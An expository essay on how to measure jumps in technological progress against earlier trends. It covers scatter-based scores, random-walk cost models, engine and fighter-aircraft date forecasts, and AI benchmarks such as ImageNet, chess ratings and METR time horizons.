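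The researcher still has to decide which start dates are defensible. Including 27 BC would extend the bridge's range to 1,849 years, and excluding 1889 would remove most of the doubt about the skyscraper. Listing the rejected dates with reasons lets readers dispute particular choices. Korzekwa's distinction between description and prediction also helps in choosing dates. A researcher asking what people could have forecast should use only start dates that made sense before the jump, while one describing the whole history can also use what happened afterwards, such as the long pause after the pyramids.

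## Measuring a jump against the scatter or length of its trend

A lead of 95 years is more remarkable if the earlier records lay close to a line than if they were scattered widely around it. The figure in years doesn't show the difference, because it depends on the average rate of progress, not on how steady the progress was. AI Impacts leaves it to the researcher to consider the scatter when judging whether a jump is robust. A statistician would usually compare the jump with the scatter of the earlier records.

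The typical size of that scatter is the *standard deviation of residuals*. To calculate it, take each earlier record's vertical distance from the trend line, square the distances, add them up, divide by the number of records minus two, and take the square root. (The minus two corrects for fitting the line's level and slope to the same records, which makes the scatter look too small.) The jump's score is then:

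score = (new record − value on the trend line for that date) ÷ standard deviation of residuals

If the trend is linear and passes through the last record, the jump's height above the line is its size in years times the annual gain. The score becomes:

score = discontinuity size × annual gain ÷ standard deviation of residuals

In AI Impacts' imaginary example, progress of two units a year would have brought the technology to 610 units, but the new record was 800. The gap is 190 units, or 95 years of progress at that rate. The jump is 38 standard deviations if the earlier records typically lay 5 units from the trend line, but only 1.9 if they typically lay 100 units away. When scatter follows a bell curve, about one point in twenty is more than two standard deviations from the line, so a jump of 1.9 is not unusual.

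The score also works when the earlier rate of progress is zero. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that coal's inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. If coal suddenly became much cheaper, the drop would equal infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate, but its score against past fluctuations would still be finite.

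### How many earlier records a score needs

The simple score treats the trend line as known, but the line is an estimate. A handful of records can fit several slopes about equally well, and the further ahead those slopes run, the more their projections differ. A *prediction interval* allows for this. It is the range in which the next point should fall with a stated probability if the trend continues:

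prediction interval = projection ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the residuals, n is the number of earlier records, x is the new record's date and x̄ is the average of the earlier dates xᵢ. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new point's scatter, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's level, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. For a 95% interval it is about 2 with many records but 12.7 with only three, because three records give a poor estimate of the scatter.

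The next table gives the score a jump needs to fall outside the 95% interval. The scores apply when the earlier records are evenly spaced and the new one arrives after the same gap.

| Earlier records | Standard deviations needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 |

A jump of 38 standard deviations is out of line even if there are only three earlier records. A jump of five standard deviations is out of line if there are five earlier records, but not if there are four.

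AI Impacts' calculation needs at least two earlier records, but two records give no scatter, since a line passes exactly through both. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities in the catalogue, seven are based on two earlier records and 41 on three to seven. For more than half of them, then, a score would be impossible or would have to be large to mean much. AI Impacts considered a scale of this kind. Its table of discontinuities has an empty column for the years of progress divided by the error in projecting equally far ahead, with a note about whether to add something like it.

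Another problem is that a series of records can only go up. The bell curve puts half of its outcomes below the trend line, but a result below the current record isn't plotted. The dots therefore don't show the full range of what people achieved, and the lower part of a prediction interval may include values too low to be a new record.

### When errors build up

The formula above also assumes that each record's error is independent of the others, so the record after an unusually high one should fall back towards the line. In technology, though, gains often persist. When a manufacturer finds a cheaper process, the saving usually lasts, and later improvements start from the lower cost.

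Farmer and Lafond therefore use a different model, a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs, and in a few cases prices, for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals, milk and beer. They dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, which left 53.

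Their forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average drift. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, just as AI Impacts' rate depends only on the first and last records. The random walk model is a better argument for this shortcut than the one AI Impacts gives. If errors build up, the records in between add nothing to the estimate of the average rate, and a projection should start from the last record rather than from a line of best fit.

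Two things make the forecast miss. Shocks pile up after the last observation, and the estimated drift is slightly wrong, which matters more with every year of projection. Together they give:

typical error after τ years = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term under the root comes from accumulated shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated drift. The terms are equal when τ, the number of years forecast ahead, equals m. For longer forecasts, the second term is larger.

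A jump would score:

score = annual log growth × discontinuity size ÷ (K × √(τ + τ²/m))

Here τ is the number of years since the last record. The numerator is the jump's height above an exponential trend, in logarithms. A researcher would compare the result with Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, so the threshold is again higher when there are few data points.

A jump of a given size gets a lower score the longer the wait since the last known cost. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, K was 0.15, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes. Suppose the next known cost is ten years ahead of the trend. The discontinuity size is then ten years, however long the wait. If the new cost comes one year after the last one, the score is 6.6, far outside the normal range. If it comes ten years after, the score is 1.8, which is unremarkable because a decade of ordinary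 shocks could easily move the cost that far.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond took six years of past data for a technology, forecast its cost in each later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond fixed this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. With the same carry-over for all technologies, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon. Some agreement was guaranteed because they chose the carry-over to fit the errors, but a single number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once. With the carry-over, the solar panels' score after ten years drops from 1.8 to 1.4.

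Longer histories also gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest history compared. This favours early start dates, at least within a decade or two, but it doesn't support averaging over the 12,000 years of building before the Eiffel Tower.

They also found that technologies that improved faster had bigger shocks, which bears on the complaint that thresholds in calendar years are too strict for fast-moving fields. Across the 53, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement, so a typical shock equals about one year of progress at 10% a year and about 0.8 years at 50%. A fast field needs a bigger multiple to get ten years ahead, but its ordinary fluctuations are also bigger. At 1% a year, a typical shock equals nearly three years of progress, so ten-year leads should be more common in slow fields.

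Some of this pattern may come from how the technologies were selected. Dropping those without significant improvement removes slow technologies with large shocks, which would otherwise weaken the relationship. The size of a ten-year lead also varies by technology, from about 21 typical shocks for transistors to ten for DNA sequencing and two or three for aluminium.

A cost that jumps far ahead of its trend over time is likely to be far ahead of its trend against cumulative production too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the random-walk forecasts with forecasts from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

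### Superconductors measured both ways

The superconductor record is useful for comparing the methods because the list of earlier records is short and nearly complete. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) measures the 1987 jump against seven earlier records. The list below combines its values with those for lead and niobium-tin from *Nonlinearities in Microwave Superconductivity* (2012). The last column is newly calculated from a line of best fit through the seven records up to 1986.

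| Year | Material | Record in kelvin | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.15 | −0.1 |
| 1913 | Lead | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1930 | Niobium | 9.26 | −1.8 |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 | 1.0 |
| 1954 | Niobium-tin | 18.1 | −1.6 |
| 1973 | Niobium-germanium | 23.2 | −3.4 |
| 1986 | Lanthanum-barium-copper oxide | 35 | 3.7 |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium-copper oxide | 93 | 61.4 |

The standard deviation of the first seven residuals is 2.7 kelvin, so the 1987 record is 22 standard deviations above the trend line, or 18 after allowing for uncertainty in the line itself. The 95% prediction interval for 1987 runs from about 23 to 40 kelvin. A new record had to exceed 35 kelvin, which rules out the lower part of that interval, but the actual record of 93 kelvin is far above the top.

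The 1986 record is less clear. It came 13 years after the previous one, and the researcher did not judge it robust. The next table scores both records, each against the records before it. The random-walk calculation stays in kelvin to match AI Impacts' linear trend, and it assumes that shocks build up steadily between records.

| Measure | 35 K in 1986 | 93 K in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Years ahead, from AI Impacts | 26 | 140 |
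| Standard deviations above a fitted line | 4.9 | 22 |
| The same, allowing for doubt about the line | 3.5 | 18 |
| Score on a random walk | 1.8 | 43 |

With so few records, a score has to reach about 2.8 in 1986 and 2.6 in 1987 to fall outside a 95% interval. These thresholds are lower than in the earlier table because the last two rows already allow for uncertainty about the trend. The 1986 record is unusual under the fitted line but not under the random walk. Shocks accumulated over 13 years produce a typical error of 4.4 kelvin, and the record was 7.8 kelvin above the projection. Over a single year the typical error is only 1.3 kelvin, so the 1987 record scores higher on the random walk than on the line.

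The 43 shouldn't be taken too literally. The shortest gap in the list is two years, so the typical error for one year depends on the assumption about how shocks build up. If the random walk uses logarithms, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, the 1987 score falls to 5.6. It falls because the early step from mercury to lead raised the record by nearly three quarters in two years, which makes the whole history look erratic in percentage terms. A score of 5.6 is still well outside the interval. The jump is also large by a simpler measure, since the step of 58 kelvin in 1987 was about five times the largest earlier step.

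Small errors in the list don't change that result. The National High Magnetic Field Laboratory's *The Early Years of Superconductivity* gives niobium nitride 15 kelvin instead of 16 and mentions a 1953 record of 17.86 kelvin that the list leaves out. *Record superconductor at 22.3 K* (Cohn, 1973) includes another missing record, putting niobium-germanium at 22.3 kelvin and the previous record holder at 20.98. Corrections of a kelvin or two could change the conclusion about 1986 but not the one about 1987.

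AI Impacts notes that theory in 1986 appeared to set a limit of about 30 kelvin, which the new material passed. This gave physicists another reason for surprise, one that no calculation from the records can include.

### A single jump or a new trend

All these scores compare one new record with an old trend. To find out whether the trend itself has changed, statisticians use tests for *structural breaks*. The simplest, the Chow test, compares one line through the whole series with two separate lines, one before a chosen date and one after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. If the researcher picked the date because the graph visibly jumps there, the test needs a stricter threshold, since the date with the largest apparent jump in any noisy series will look like a break.

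These tests need several records from after the jump. A line with any slope can pass through a single point, so one new record can't show whether progress will return to its old pace or continue at a faster one. On the day of a discovery, someone can calculate the jump's size in years or its score, but can't yet run a useful break test on the new slope.

For superconductors, the answer can depend heavily on how long one waits before testing the series. Physics Today's *Critical Temperature Nears 135 K in a Mercury‐Based Superconductor* (1993) reports that a thallium compound reached 125 kelvin in 1988 and that a group in Zurich passed 130 in 1993. Anyone testing the series in 1993 would have seen a jump followed by much faster progress.

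The faster pace didn't last. Mercury-based materials brought the record at ordinary pressure to 133 kelvin, and it stayed there for 33 years, until researchers at the University of Houston reached 151 kelvin, as ASME's *Pressure Quenching Superconductors* reports. (Other materials have gone higher under extreme pressure.) The gain of 18 kelvin in 33 years averages about 0.55 kelvin a year, close to the old rate of 0.41. With the later data, the history looks more like a jump and a short burst of progress, after which the old pace more or less resumed.

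Farmer and Lafond also had several clear breaks in their cost data. They didn't model these separately, so their measured forecast errors already include the effect of unexpected changes in trend. The breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting fail.

### Two other scales

AI Impacts' table of discontinuities gives two more measures of size. One is the *factor change*, the new record divided by the previous one. It measures how much better the new version is for a user, whatever the earlier trend was.

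The other measure divides the discontinuity size by the number of years from the trend's start date to its last record. The George Washington Bridge was 132 years ahead of a trend that had lasted 103 years, so its ratio is 1.28.

| Event | How much better? (factor change) | How early? (years) | How big beside all the earlier progress? (years ÷ trend length) | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Monument, tallest ever built | 1.06 | 106 | 0.01 | No |
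| Eiffel Tower, tallest ever built | 1.77 | 9,449 | 0.80 | No |
| Eiffel Tower, tallest standing | 1.77 | 54 | 5.44 | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge | 1.89 | 132 | 1.28 | Yes |
| Fairey Delta 2 | 1.38 | 19 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Slow light, 1999 | 5,867 | 37 | 1.11 | No |
| First nuclear weapons | 2,432 | 6,802 | 5.96 | Yes |

The heading of the fourth column follows from some simple algebra. On a linear trend, the annual gain is the total earlier gain divided by the trend's length. Put this into the formula for discontinuity size, divide by the length, and the result is:

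years ÷ trend length = (jump ÷ total earlier gain) − (years since the last record ÷ trend length)

Apart from the correction for waiting, the score is the new record's gain divided by the total gain over the trend. The bridge added 1,651 feet, while earlier records had added a total of 1,273 feet since 1826. On an exponential trend, gains are counted in doublings instead of feet. Nuclear weapons score 5.96 because they added about six times as many doublings as explosives had gone through since the year 800.

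A slow rate no longer inflates the result, because it lasted for a correspondingly long time. The Eiffel Tower added 131 metres to a record that had risen by 164 metres since 10,000 BC, so its 9,449 years become 0.80.

A later start date can still make the score much bigger. The Empire State Building scores 0.40 if its trend begins with the Washington Monument in 1884, but about 3.3 if it begins with the Eiffel Tower in 1889, because the total earlier gain is then only 19 metres.

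### Comparing trend length with the robust judgements

A score of 1 is a natural cut-off because it means that one record added about as much as the entire trend before it. For this and other cut-offs, the table below shows how many of the 20 robust discontinuities each one selects, and how many it selects of the 68 that the researcher rejected. The counts are new calculations from AI Impacts' figures.

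| Rule | Robust ones selected (of 20) | Rejected ones selected (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 years | 14 | 25 |
| New record at least double the last | 14 | 12 |
| Years ÷ trend length at least 1 | 16 | 9 |
| The same, with at least five earlier records | 11 | 0 |

Years divided by trend length matches the researcher's judgement in 75 of the 88 cases, compared with 57 for the 100-year line. But most discontinuities weren't robust, so a rule that rejected all of them would match in 68 cases.

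The nine mistaken selections come from five events. Columbus's second voyage accounts for three, two aircraft (the Focke-Wulf Condor and the Lockheed Constellation) for two each, and the Chakzam Bridge and the 1999 slow-light experiment for one each. Each event had only two to four earlier records. Trend length is measured in years, not data points, so the Chakzam Bridge has a 1,400-year trend that contains only four bridges.

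The rule also misses four robust discontinuities. The Burj Khalifa, in the series for buildings, falls just short at 0.94. The Fairey Delta 2 scores 0.37, and the warship *Warrior* scores 0.35 for tonnage and 0.26 for weight. These jumps were small compared with the long progress before them, but their trends had between 10 and 60 earlier records, enough to make a modest departure clear. Measuring the jump against scatter suits such cases better, provided the score allows for errors that build up.

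Requiring at least five earlier records removes all nine mistakes, but it also drops the Pyramid of Djoser, the first intercontinental missile and the Eiffel Tower. The rule comes from looking at the mistakes first, so its success in removing them is only weak evidence that it would work on new cases.

A high score on this scale also means that the figure in years is imprecise. The old trend would have taken about six times its own length to catch up with nuclear weapons. If explosives followed Farmer and Lafond's random walk, uncertainty about the drift would add six times as much to the squared error of a projection that far ahead as the shocks would. Nuclear weapons were plainly out of line with earlier explosives, but the estimate of 7,000 years for their jump could be wrong by thousands of years.

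## How well earlier trends predict dates

If a technology jumps 95 years ahead, a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been wrong by 95 years. It is easier to judge how remarkable that error is if we know how far such forecasts miss when nothing unusual happens. Korzekwa's distinction between describing past progress and simulating a forecast of it is important here.

If the trend before a jump was clear, extending it both describes the old pace and gives the forecast that someone relying only on the trend would have made, so the two approaches usually lead to the same calculation. The answers differ when people at the time knew less than we do now, or knew something the graph doesn't show.

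### What a forecaster could have known

The transatlantic steamship records looked clearly linear only after later liners had added to them. With the hindsight of those later voyages, Korzekwa estimates that steamships would have needed about 500 years to match the first non-stop flight of 1919. (AI Impacts' catalogue gives 351 years.) A forecaster in 1919 who mistook the trend for an exponential one would have been wrong by only about a century.

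The second working transatlantic telegraph cable was more than 1,300 years ahead of a straight line through the earlier records, but people at the time knew more than those records show. The first cable had worked extremely badly. The second was about as good as a typical high-performance cable of its day, so its speed would not have astonished anyone who knew about telegraphs. Extending the line would not have answered the questions that Korzekwa suggests a sensible forecaster would have asked: how long it would take to get a normal cable working across the Atlantic, or when somebody would pay for another expedition.

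Forecasters may also have lacked records that historians have since collected. Advances in bridges, tall buildings and military technology happened in different parts of the world, and probably nobody had a full list of them. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that, because of wartime secrecy, no single person in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear weapons programmes.

Korzekwa accepts that simulated forecasts would correct misleading results like the telegraph's, and that good ones might be more useful for predicting the future. AI Impacts still preferred description, partly because outsiders can't easily check guesses about an imaginary forecaster. Other researchers can also reuse a description, for instance to measure how much a typical major advance improves on what came before. It is also easier to start with a description and then test forecasting methods on it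 than to do the reverse.

Anyone testing a forecast first needs dated records, but describing past progress doesn't show how large an ordinary forecasting error is. Farmer and Lafond measured the errors in predictions of what a technology would cost on a given date. Researchers working on jet engines and fighter aircraft instead predicted the date on which a given performance would be reached, so their errors are already in years.

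### Predicting an engine's date from its performance

RAND's "time of arrival" method reverses the usual trend line by calculating a date from an engine's performance. Nelson's equation, based on American military engines from 1942 to 1972, has five characteristics and roughly this form:

expected date = constant + a × ln(temperature) + b × ln(pressure) + c × ln(thrust) − d × ln(weight) − e × ln(fuel use)

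Temperature is that of the gas entering the turbine. The pressure term is the engine's compression multiplied by the greatest air pressure it meets in flight, and fuel use is the fuel burned per unit of thrust. A regression, the statistical method used to find a line of best fit, chooses the numbers a to e that bring the expected dates as close as possible to the real ones. The signs of these numbers made sense to engineers, since hotter and more powerful engines had later expected dates, while heavier and less fuel-efficient ones had earlier dates.

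Nelson counted time in quarters of a year from October 1942, when the first American jet aircraft flew. If an engine is expected to pass its 150-hour qualification test in quarter 72 and passes in quarter 60, it is twelve quarters, or three years, ahead of its time. This residual is already a length of time, so unlike in AI Impacts' calculation, it doesn't have to be divided by an annual gain.

In Nelson's cost equations, an engine's development cost rises with its thrust, its top speed, the length of its development and the number of quarters it is ahead of the trend. A planner could therefore estimate the extra cost of demanding a given level of performance sooner. Birkler and Nelson (1978), in *Development, acquisition, and operating and support cost methods for aircraft turbine engines*, recommended using the method while a weapon is still a concept. Birkler, Garfinkle and Marks (1982),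 in *Development and Production Cost Estimating Relationships for Aircraft Turbine Engines*, produced new equations from a larger database.

Nelson also followed 13 engines that manufacturers kept improving after the test. Each engine's expected date advanced by less than one year per calendar year. This is unsurprising, because an improved version has to keep much of the existing hardware. A new version of an old engine therefore tends to look late compared with new designs.

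Two decades later, Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2002), in *Military Jet Engine Acquisition*, tried the equation on 105 engines. Its typical error was 22.5 quarters, or about 5.6 years, even for the engines they had used to fit it. Thrust and fuel use no longer improved the predictions, and the errors were larger for engines with later predicted dates. Their test differed from the original because they had to leave air pressure in flight out of the pressure term and they counted every version of an engine separately, which probably added some late-looking engines to the sample.

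Turbofans, which send part of their air around the engine's core, followed a different trend from the older turbojets. For 56 turbofans alone, the typical error was about a fifth of the time between 1942 and the expected date, or around eight years for an engine expected in 1982. For 18 entirely new turbofan designs, the error was about half as large.

The turbofan equation gave dates that were too late for the older engines and too early for the recent ones. Younossi and colleagues suggest that military performance may no longer have been engine makers' main goal. Airlines had come to care about noise and emissions, and the government may have preferred modest improvements to revolutionary engines. But some of the pattern would appear even if nothing had changed, because a regression's predictions bunch towards the middle of the period when the characteristics explain only part of the variation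 in dates. The turbofan equation explained about half of the variation (measured in logarithms), so its predictions were, on average, only about half as far from the middle as the real dates. A poor fit can therefore make an old engine look ahead of its time and a new one look behind.

An early arrival was also a poor indicator of how hard an engine had been to develop. Among the turbofans, the number of quarters ahead of the trend explained only about 1% of the variation in development time.

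### What the equation leaves out

Nelson compared the military engines with 11 commercial ones and found the commercial engines about two and a half years behind. Nearly all the commercial engines were direct derivatives of military ones, and Nelson attributes the lag to the higher reliability that airlines wanted. The equation doesn't include reliability, so it predicts too early a date for an engine that gives up some performance to be more reliable.

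Alexander and Mitchell (1984), in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, examined this problem for RAND using milling machines, airliners and turbine engines. They defined technological change as the change in the labour, materials and other inputs needed to make a product with fixed characteristics. By that definition, an engine that is better only because its maker spent more on it is not an advance in technology. After estimating equations for all three products, they concluded that omitted variables make a product's characteristics an "uncertain" shortcut to its value and performance.

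The warning applies even more to AI Impacts' record series, each of which tracks only one characteristic. If an engine gains thrust by becoming heavier, a series of record thrusts would count the whole gain as progress, whereas an equation with five characteristics at least accounts for the weight.

### Seven fighters after 1960

The errors so far are for engines that the researchers had already used to fit their equations, which makes a method look more accurate than it is. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) ran a harder test in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, using data on American fighters that the forecaster Joseph Martino had published in 1993. They fitted their models to the 19 fighters that first flew before 1960, then used the models to predict when seven later ones would first fly. This is like the task of a defence analyst in 1960 who knows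 what the seven aircraft will be able to do but not when they will fly.

The regression uses four characteristics. With its published numbers rounded, it is:

first flight = 1937.4 + 6.9 × top speed + 4.0 × hours between failures + 0.0027 × payload + 0.34 × missile range

Top speed is in multiples of the speed of sound, payload is in pounds, and missile range is the distance in miles at which the aircraft can hit targets beyond the pilot's sight. The equation gives a date of about 1956 for an aircraft that flies at one and a half times the speed of sound, runs for an hour between failures, carries 1,000 pounds and has missiles with a five-mile range. Another 1,000 pounds of payload would move the date back by 2.7 years. The equation fitted the 19 early fighters well, with a standard error (typical miss) of 3.18 years.

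Inman and colleagues compared the regression with a frontier method, which uses only the best aircraft so far. The *frontier* is the best performance available from any existing fighter or weighted average of several. When a new fighter passes the frontier, the size of the gain and the time since the earlier aircraft give a rate of progress. For example, the F-84 flew two years after the F-80, the first American jet fighter in the data, so the annual growth factor was the square root of the factor by which the F-84 passed the F-80. The average of these rates is the speed at which the frontier moves.

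To predict when a later aircraft will fly, the method measures how far it lies beyond the 1959 frontier. No mix of the early fighters reached more than 30% of the F-15's level on all four characteristics at once, so the frontier had to grow by a factor of about 3.3. The published dates imply growth of about 7% a year, and at that rate this takes 18 years. The aircraft in the closest mix had an average date of 1956, which gives a predicted date of 1974 for the F-15. It flew in 1972, two years earlier than predicted. This is the exponential calculation from AI Impacts' method, applied to four characteristics together.

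The table gives both predictions for each aircraft. A positive number means the aircraft flew before its predicted date, and a negative number means it flew after.

| Aircraft | First flight | Regression's date | Years early | Frontier's date | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1959 | −7.75 | 1964 | −2.96 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1963 | −8.39 | 1977 | 6.02 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1976 | 5.31 | 1978 | 7.02 |
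| F-15 | 1972 | 1968 | −4.36 | 1974 | 1.97 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1968 | −6.18 | 1972 | −2.19 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1972 | −6.25 | 1976 | −1.64 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1975 | −6.90 | 1978 | −4.24 |

Counting early and late errors alike, the regression's predicted dates were off by an average of about 6.4 years and the frontier method's by about 3.7. Calculated the same way as the standard error, the regression's typical error was 6.6 years, twice its error on the aircraft used for fitting.

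The forecasts reached up to 22 years ahead and missed by an average of 3.7 years, which is no better than a much cruder forecast. An analyst who knew only that seven fighters would fly between 1960 and 1982 could have guessed the midpoint, 1971, for every one of them and also missed by an average of 3.7 years.

The regression, however, is better than its average error suggests. Excluding the F-5E, it put the other six aircraft in the right order, and its dates for all six were between 4 and 8.5 years too early. Adding 6.6 years to each predicted date would put all six within 2.3 years of the actual dates. Nobody could have known that correction in 1960, but it shows that the six predictions mostly shared one error. This suggests that the 1950s trend had stopped holding for aircraft generally, though someone who measured only the F-16 would conclude that it was six years behind the trend.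 The F-4E may be a special case, since it was a later version of a fighter that first flew in 1958, very close to the date the regression predicted.

The frontier dates also depend on details of the method. In a 2005 conference paper, *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon used the same data and broadly the same method as in the 2006 paper, but dated the F-14 to 1968 instead of 1977. The aircraft is three years late by the 1968 date and six years early by the 1977 date. The 2006 paper marks the dates for the F-14 and the F-5E as uncertain because more than one mix of early fighters fits each aircraft equally well, and the mixes have different average dates.

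Some hindsight also remained in the test. Martino chose the four characteristics from 17, partly with a statistical procedure, using data on fighters up to 1982. An analyst in 1960 would have had to guess which characteristics would matter.

### Why the F-5E looked early

The F-5E was the only one of the seven aircraft that flew well before both predicted dates, 5.3 years before the regression date and 7.0 years before the frontier date. In speed, reliability, payload and missiles taken together, it resembled a fighter from the later 1970s. But its range was only 120 miles, the shortest of any aircraft in the comparison. Its designers had given up range to improve the other features, and neither method included range. Martino had already found that the F-5E flew earlier than predicted and gave the same explanation.

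The frontier method is particularly prone to this error because its score is limited by the characteristic on which the new aircraft is furthest ahead. A fighter five times as good as any predecessor in one respect scores at most 20%, even if it is ordinary in every other respect. At 7% a year, a fivefold lead equals about 24 years of progress. A record series with a single metric has the same problem, and it includes no other characteristics that might reveal the trade-off.

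Adding range to the regression would probably have helped with the F-5E, but 19 aircraft are too few for adding many more characteristics, especially when several of them rise together. Martino's alternative was to have experts weight a longer list of characteristics and combine them into one score. Inman and colleagues left that method out of their test because any expert they asked would already know what happened after 1960.

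### American and Soviet fighters

The same kind of equation can compare two countries. *Measuring technological trends* (Bongers and Torres, 2014) related the first-flight dates of American and Soviet or Russian jet fighters to their characteristics. *Progreso tecnológico, precios hedónicos y aprendizaje en la práctica* (Bongers, 2015) explains that this makes it possible to rate each model as ahead of or behind the industry's trend when it first flew. The American fighters were about two years ahead on average, though the lead switched between the two countries as new models appeared.

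Two years is less than the typical error for a single fighter, but averages are more precise. If each country had 20 fighters, and the errors were independent with the same 3.18-year spread as in the earlier regression, the difference between the two averages would have a typical error of about one year. But the errors may well not be independent. If Soviet designers consistently valued something that the equation omits, all their aircraft would look a little late, and adding more aircraft wouldn't correct that bias.

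Bongers and Torres also conclude that the F-22, an American stealth fighter, put the United States about 20 years ahead of Russia, an unprecedented gap in their data. That figure is based on one aircraft, so errors can't average out, but it is also well above the errors that Inman and colleagues found. However, Inman and colleagues had warned that a model of fighters after 1982 would probably need to include stealth, which none of the early aircraft had. A trend from before a characteristic existed can't show how many years of progress that characteristic is worth.

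### What these errors mean for a ten-year threshold

All 14 predictions for the later fighters were off by less than ten years, but ten years is not far beyond the usual errors. The next table shows how often an ordinary product would seem at least ten years early by chance if errors followed a bell curve centred on zero.

| Forecasts | Typical error in years | Share at least ten years early |
|---|---|---|
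| Regression, on the 19 fighters used to fit it | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| Frontier method, on seven later fighters | 4.2 | 0.9% |
| Time of arrival, on 105 engines | 5.6 | 4% |
| Regression, on seven later fighters | 6.6 | 6% |

These shares are rough, because seven aircraft give a poor estimate of the typical error and the regression's errors on them were nearly all in the other direction. If the typical error is the smallest of these, a ten-year lead is strong evidence that something unusual happened. If it matches the engine study's, about four in every hundred ordinary engines would pass AI Impacts' lower threshold, and a researcher who searched many records for jumps would be sure to find some. AI Impacts therefore has good reason to judge separately whether each jump is robust. A lead of 100 years is at least 15 times any of these errors, so ordinary prediction errors of this kind can't explain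 it.

These figures may not apply to other technologies, because the same error in performance equals more years where progress is slower. At 7% a year, the frontier method's typical miss of 4.2 years corresponds to a performance error of about a third. In a field that improves by 1% a year, the same error equals about 28 years. Slow technologies tend to fluctuate less, as Farmer and Lafond found, but not by enough to cancel the difference.

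Fighters and their engines were also unusually good subjects for this kind of forecast. Governments kept ordering new models for decades, asked for much the same qualities each time, and recorded the results in detail. *The Aviation Paradox* makes a related argument about the reliability of airliners rather than their dates. Manufacturers and regulators learned to predict reliability by keeping close to one basic design and studying its service record. Their knowledge was so specific to that design that it would have helped little with a radically different aircraft such as Concorde, let alone another technology.

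Even within military aviation, the turbojet trend did not fit turbofans, and the 1950s fighter trend predicted dates several years too early for most later aircraft. To find the usual error for bridges or explosives, a researcher has to hide the later records in that field and predict their dates from the earlier ones. Many of AI Impacts' trends have too few records for this, so nobody can tell whether a ten-year error is large or normal for them.

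## Years and months of progress in measurements of AI

AI Impacts began its investigation because of AI, but only two of its case studies measure what AI programs can do. Neither contains a jump of ten years.

In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the annual ImageNet competition. The best error rates in the two earlier competitions were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. The rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year, so AlexNet's further drop of 9.4 points equalled almost four years of progress, or about three after subtracting the year that had passed. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives four years if the trend is in the logarithm of the error rate and six if it is in the inverse. All three estimates depend on a single year's improvement. If the 2010 winner had mislabelled 27.2% instead of 28.2%,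 the estimate of three years would have been nearly six.

Chess programs have a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and finds a notable jump in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. An older AI Impacts page dated the jump to 2007 and put it at a little over five years. Part of the jump came from new test conditions, because the association started using a faster computer at about the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The software had improved too, since two other rating lists also jumped around then without changing their hardware.

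### Task length

Since 2025, the best-known measure of AI progress has been the *time horizon*, calculated by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR did this with a set of 228 tasks. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then tried the tasks, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

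log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(task length)

Here p is the system's chance of success, α reflects its ability, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the time horizon is α ÷ β. This calculation doesn't use release dates, so the trend appears only when somebody plots the horizons against those dates.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A system with four times the horizon of its best predecessor is two doublings ahead, which equals about 14 months of progress by the first estimate and about seven by the second, before subtracting the time between the two releases.

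AI Impacts' thresholds are far out of reach at these rates. A ten-year jump would require a horizon about 145,000 times as long as the previous system's if horizons double every seven months, and about 10 billion times as long if they double every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours, and 10 billion times that is more than 30 million years of non-stop human work.

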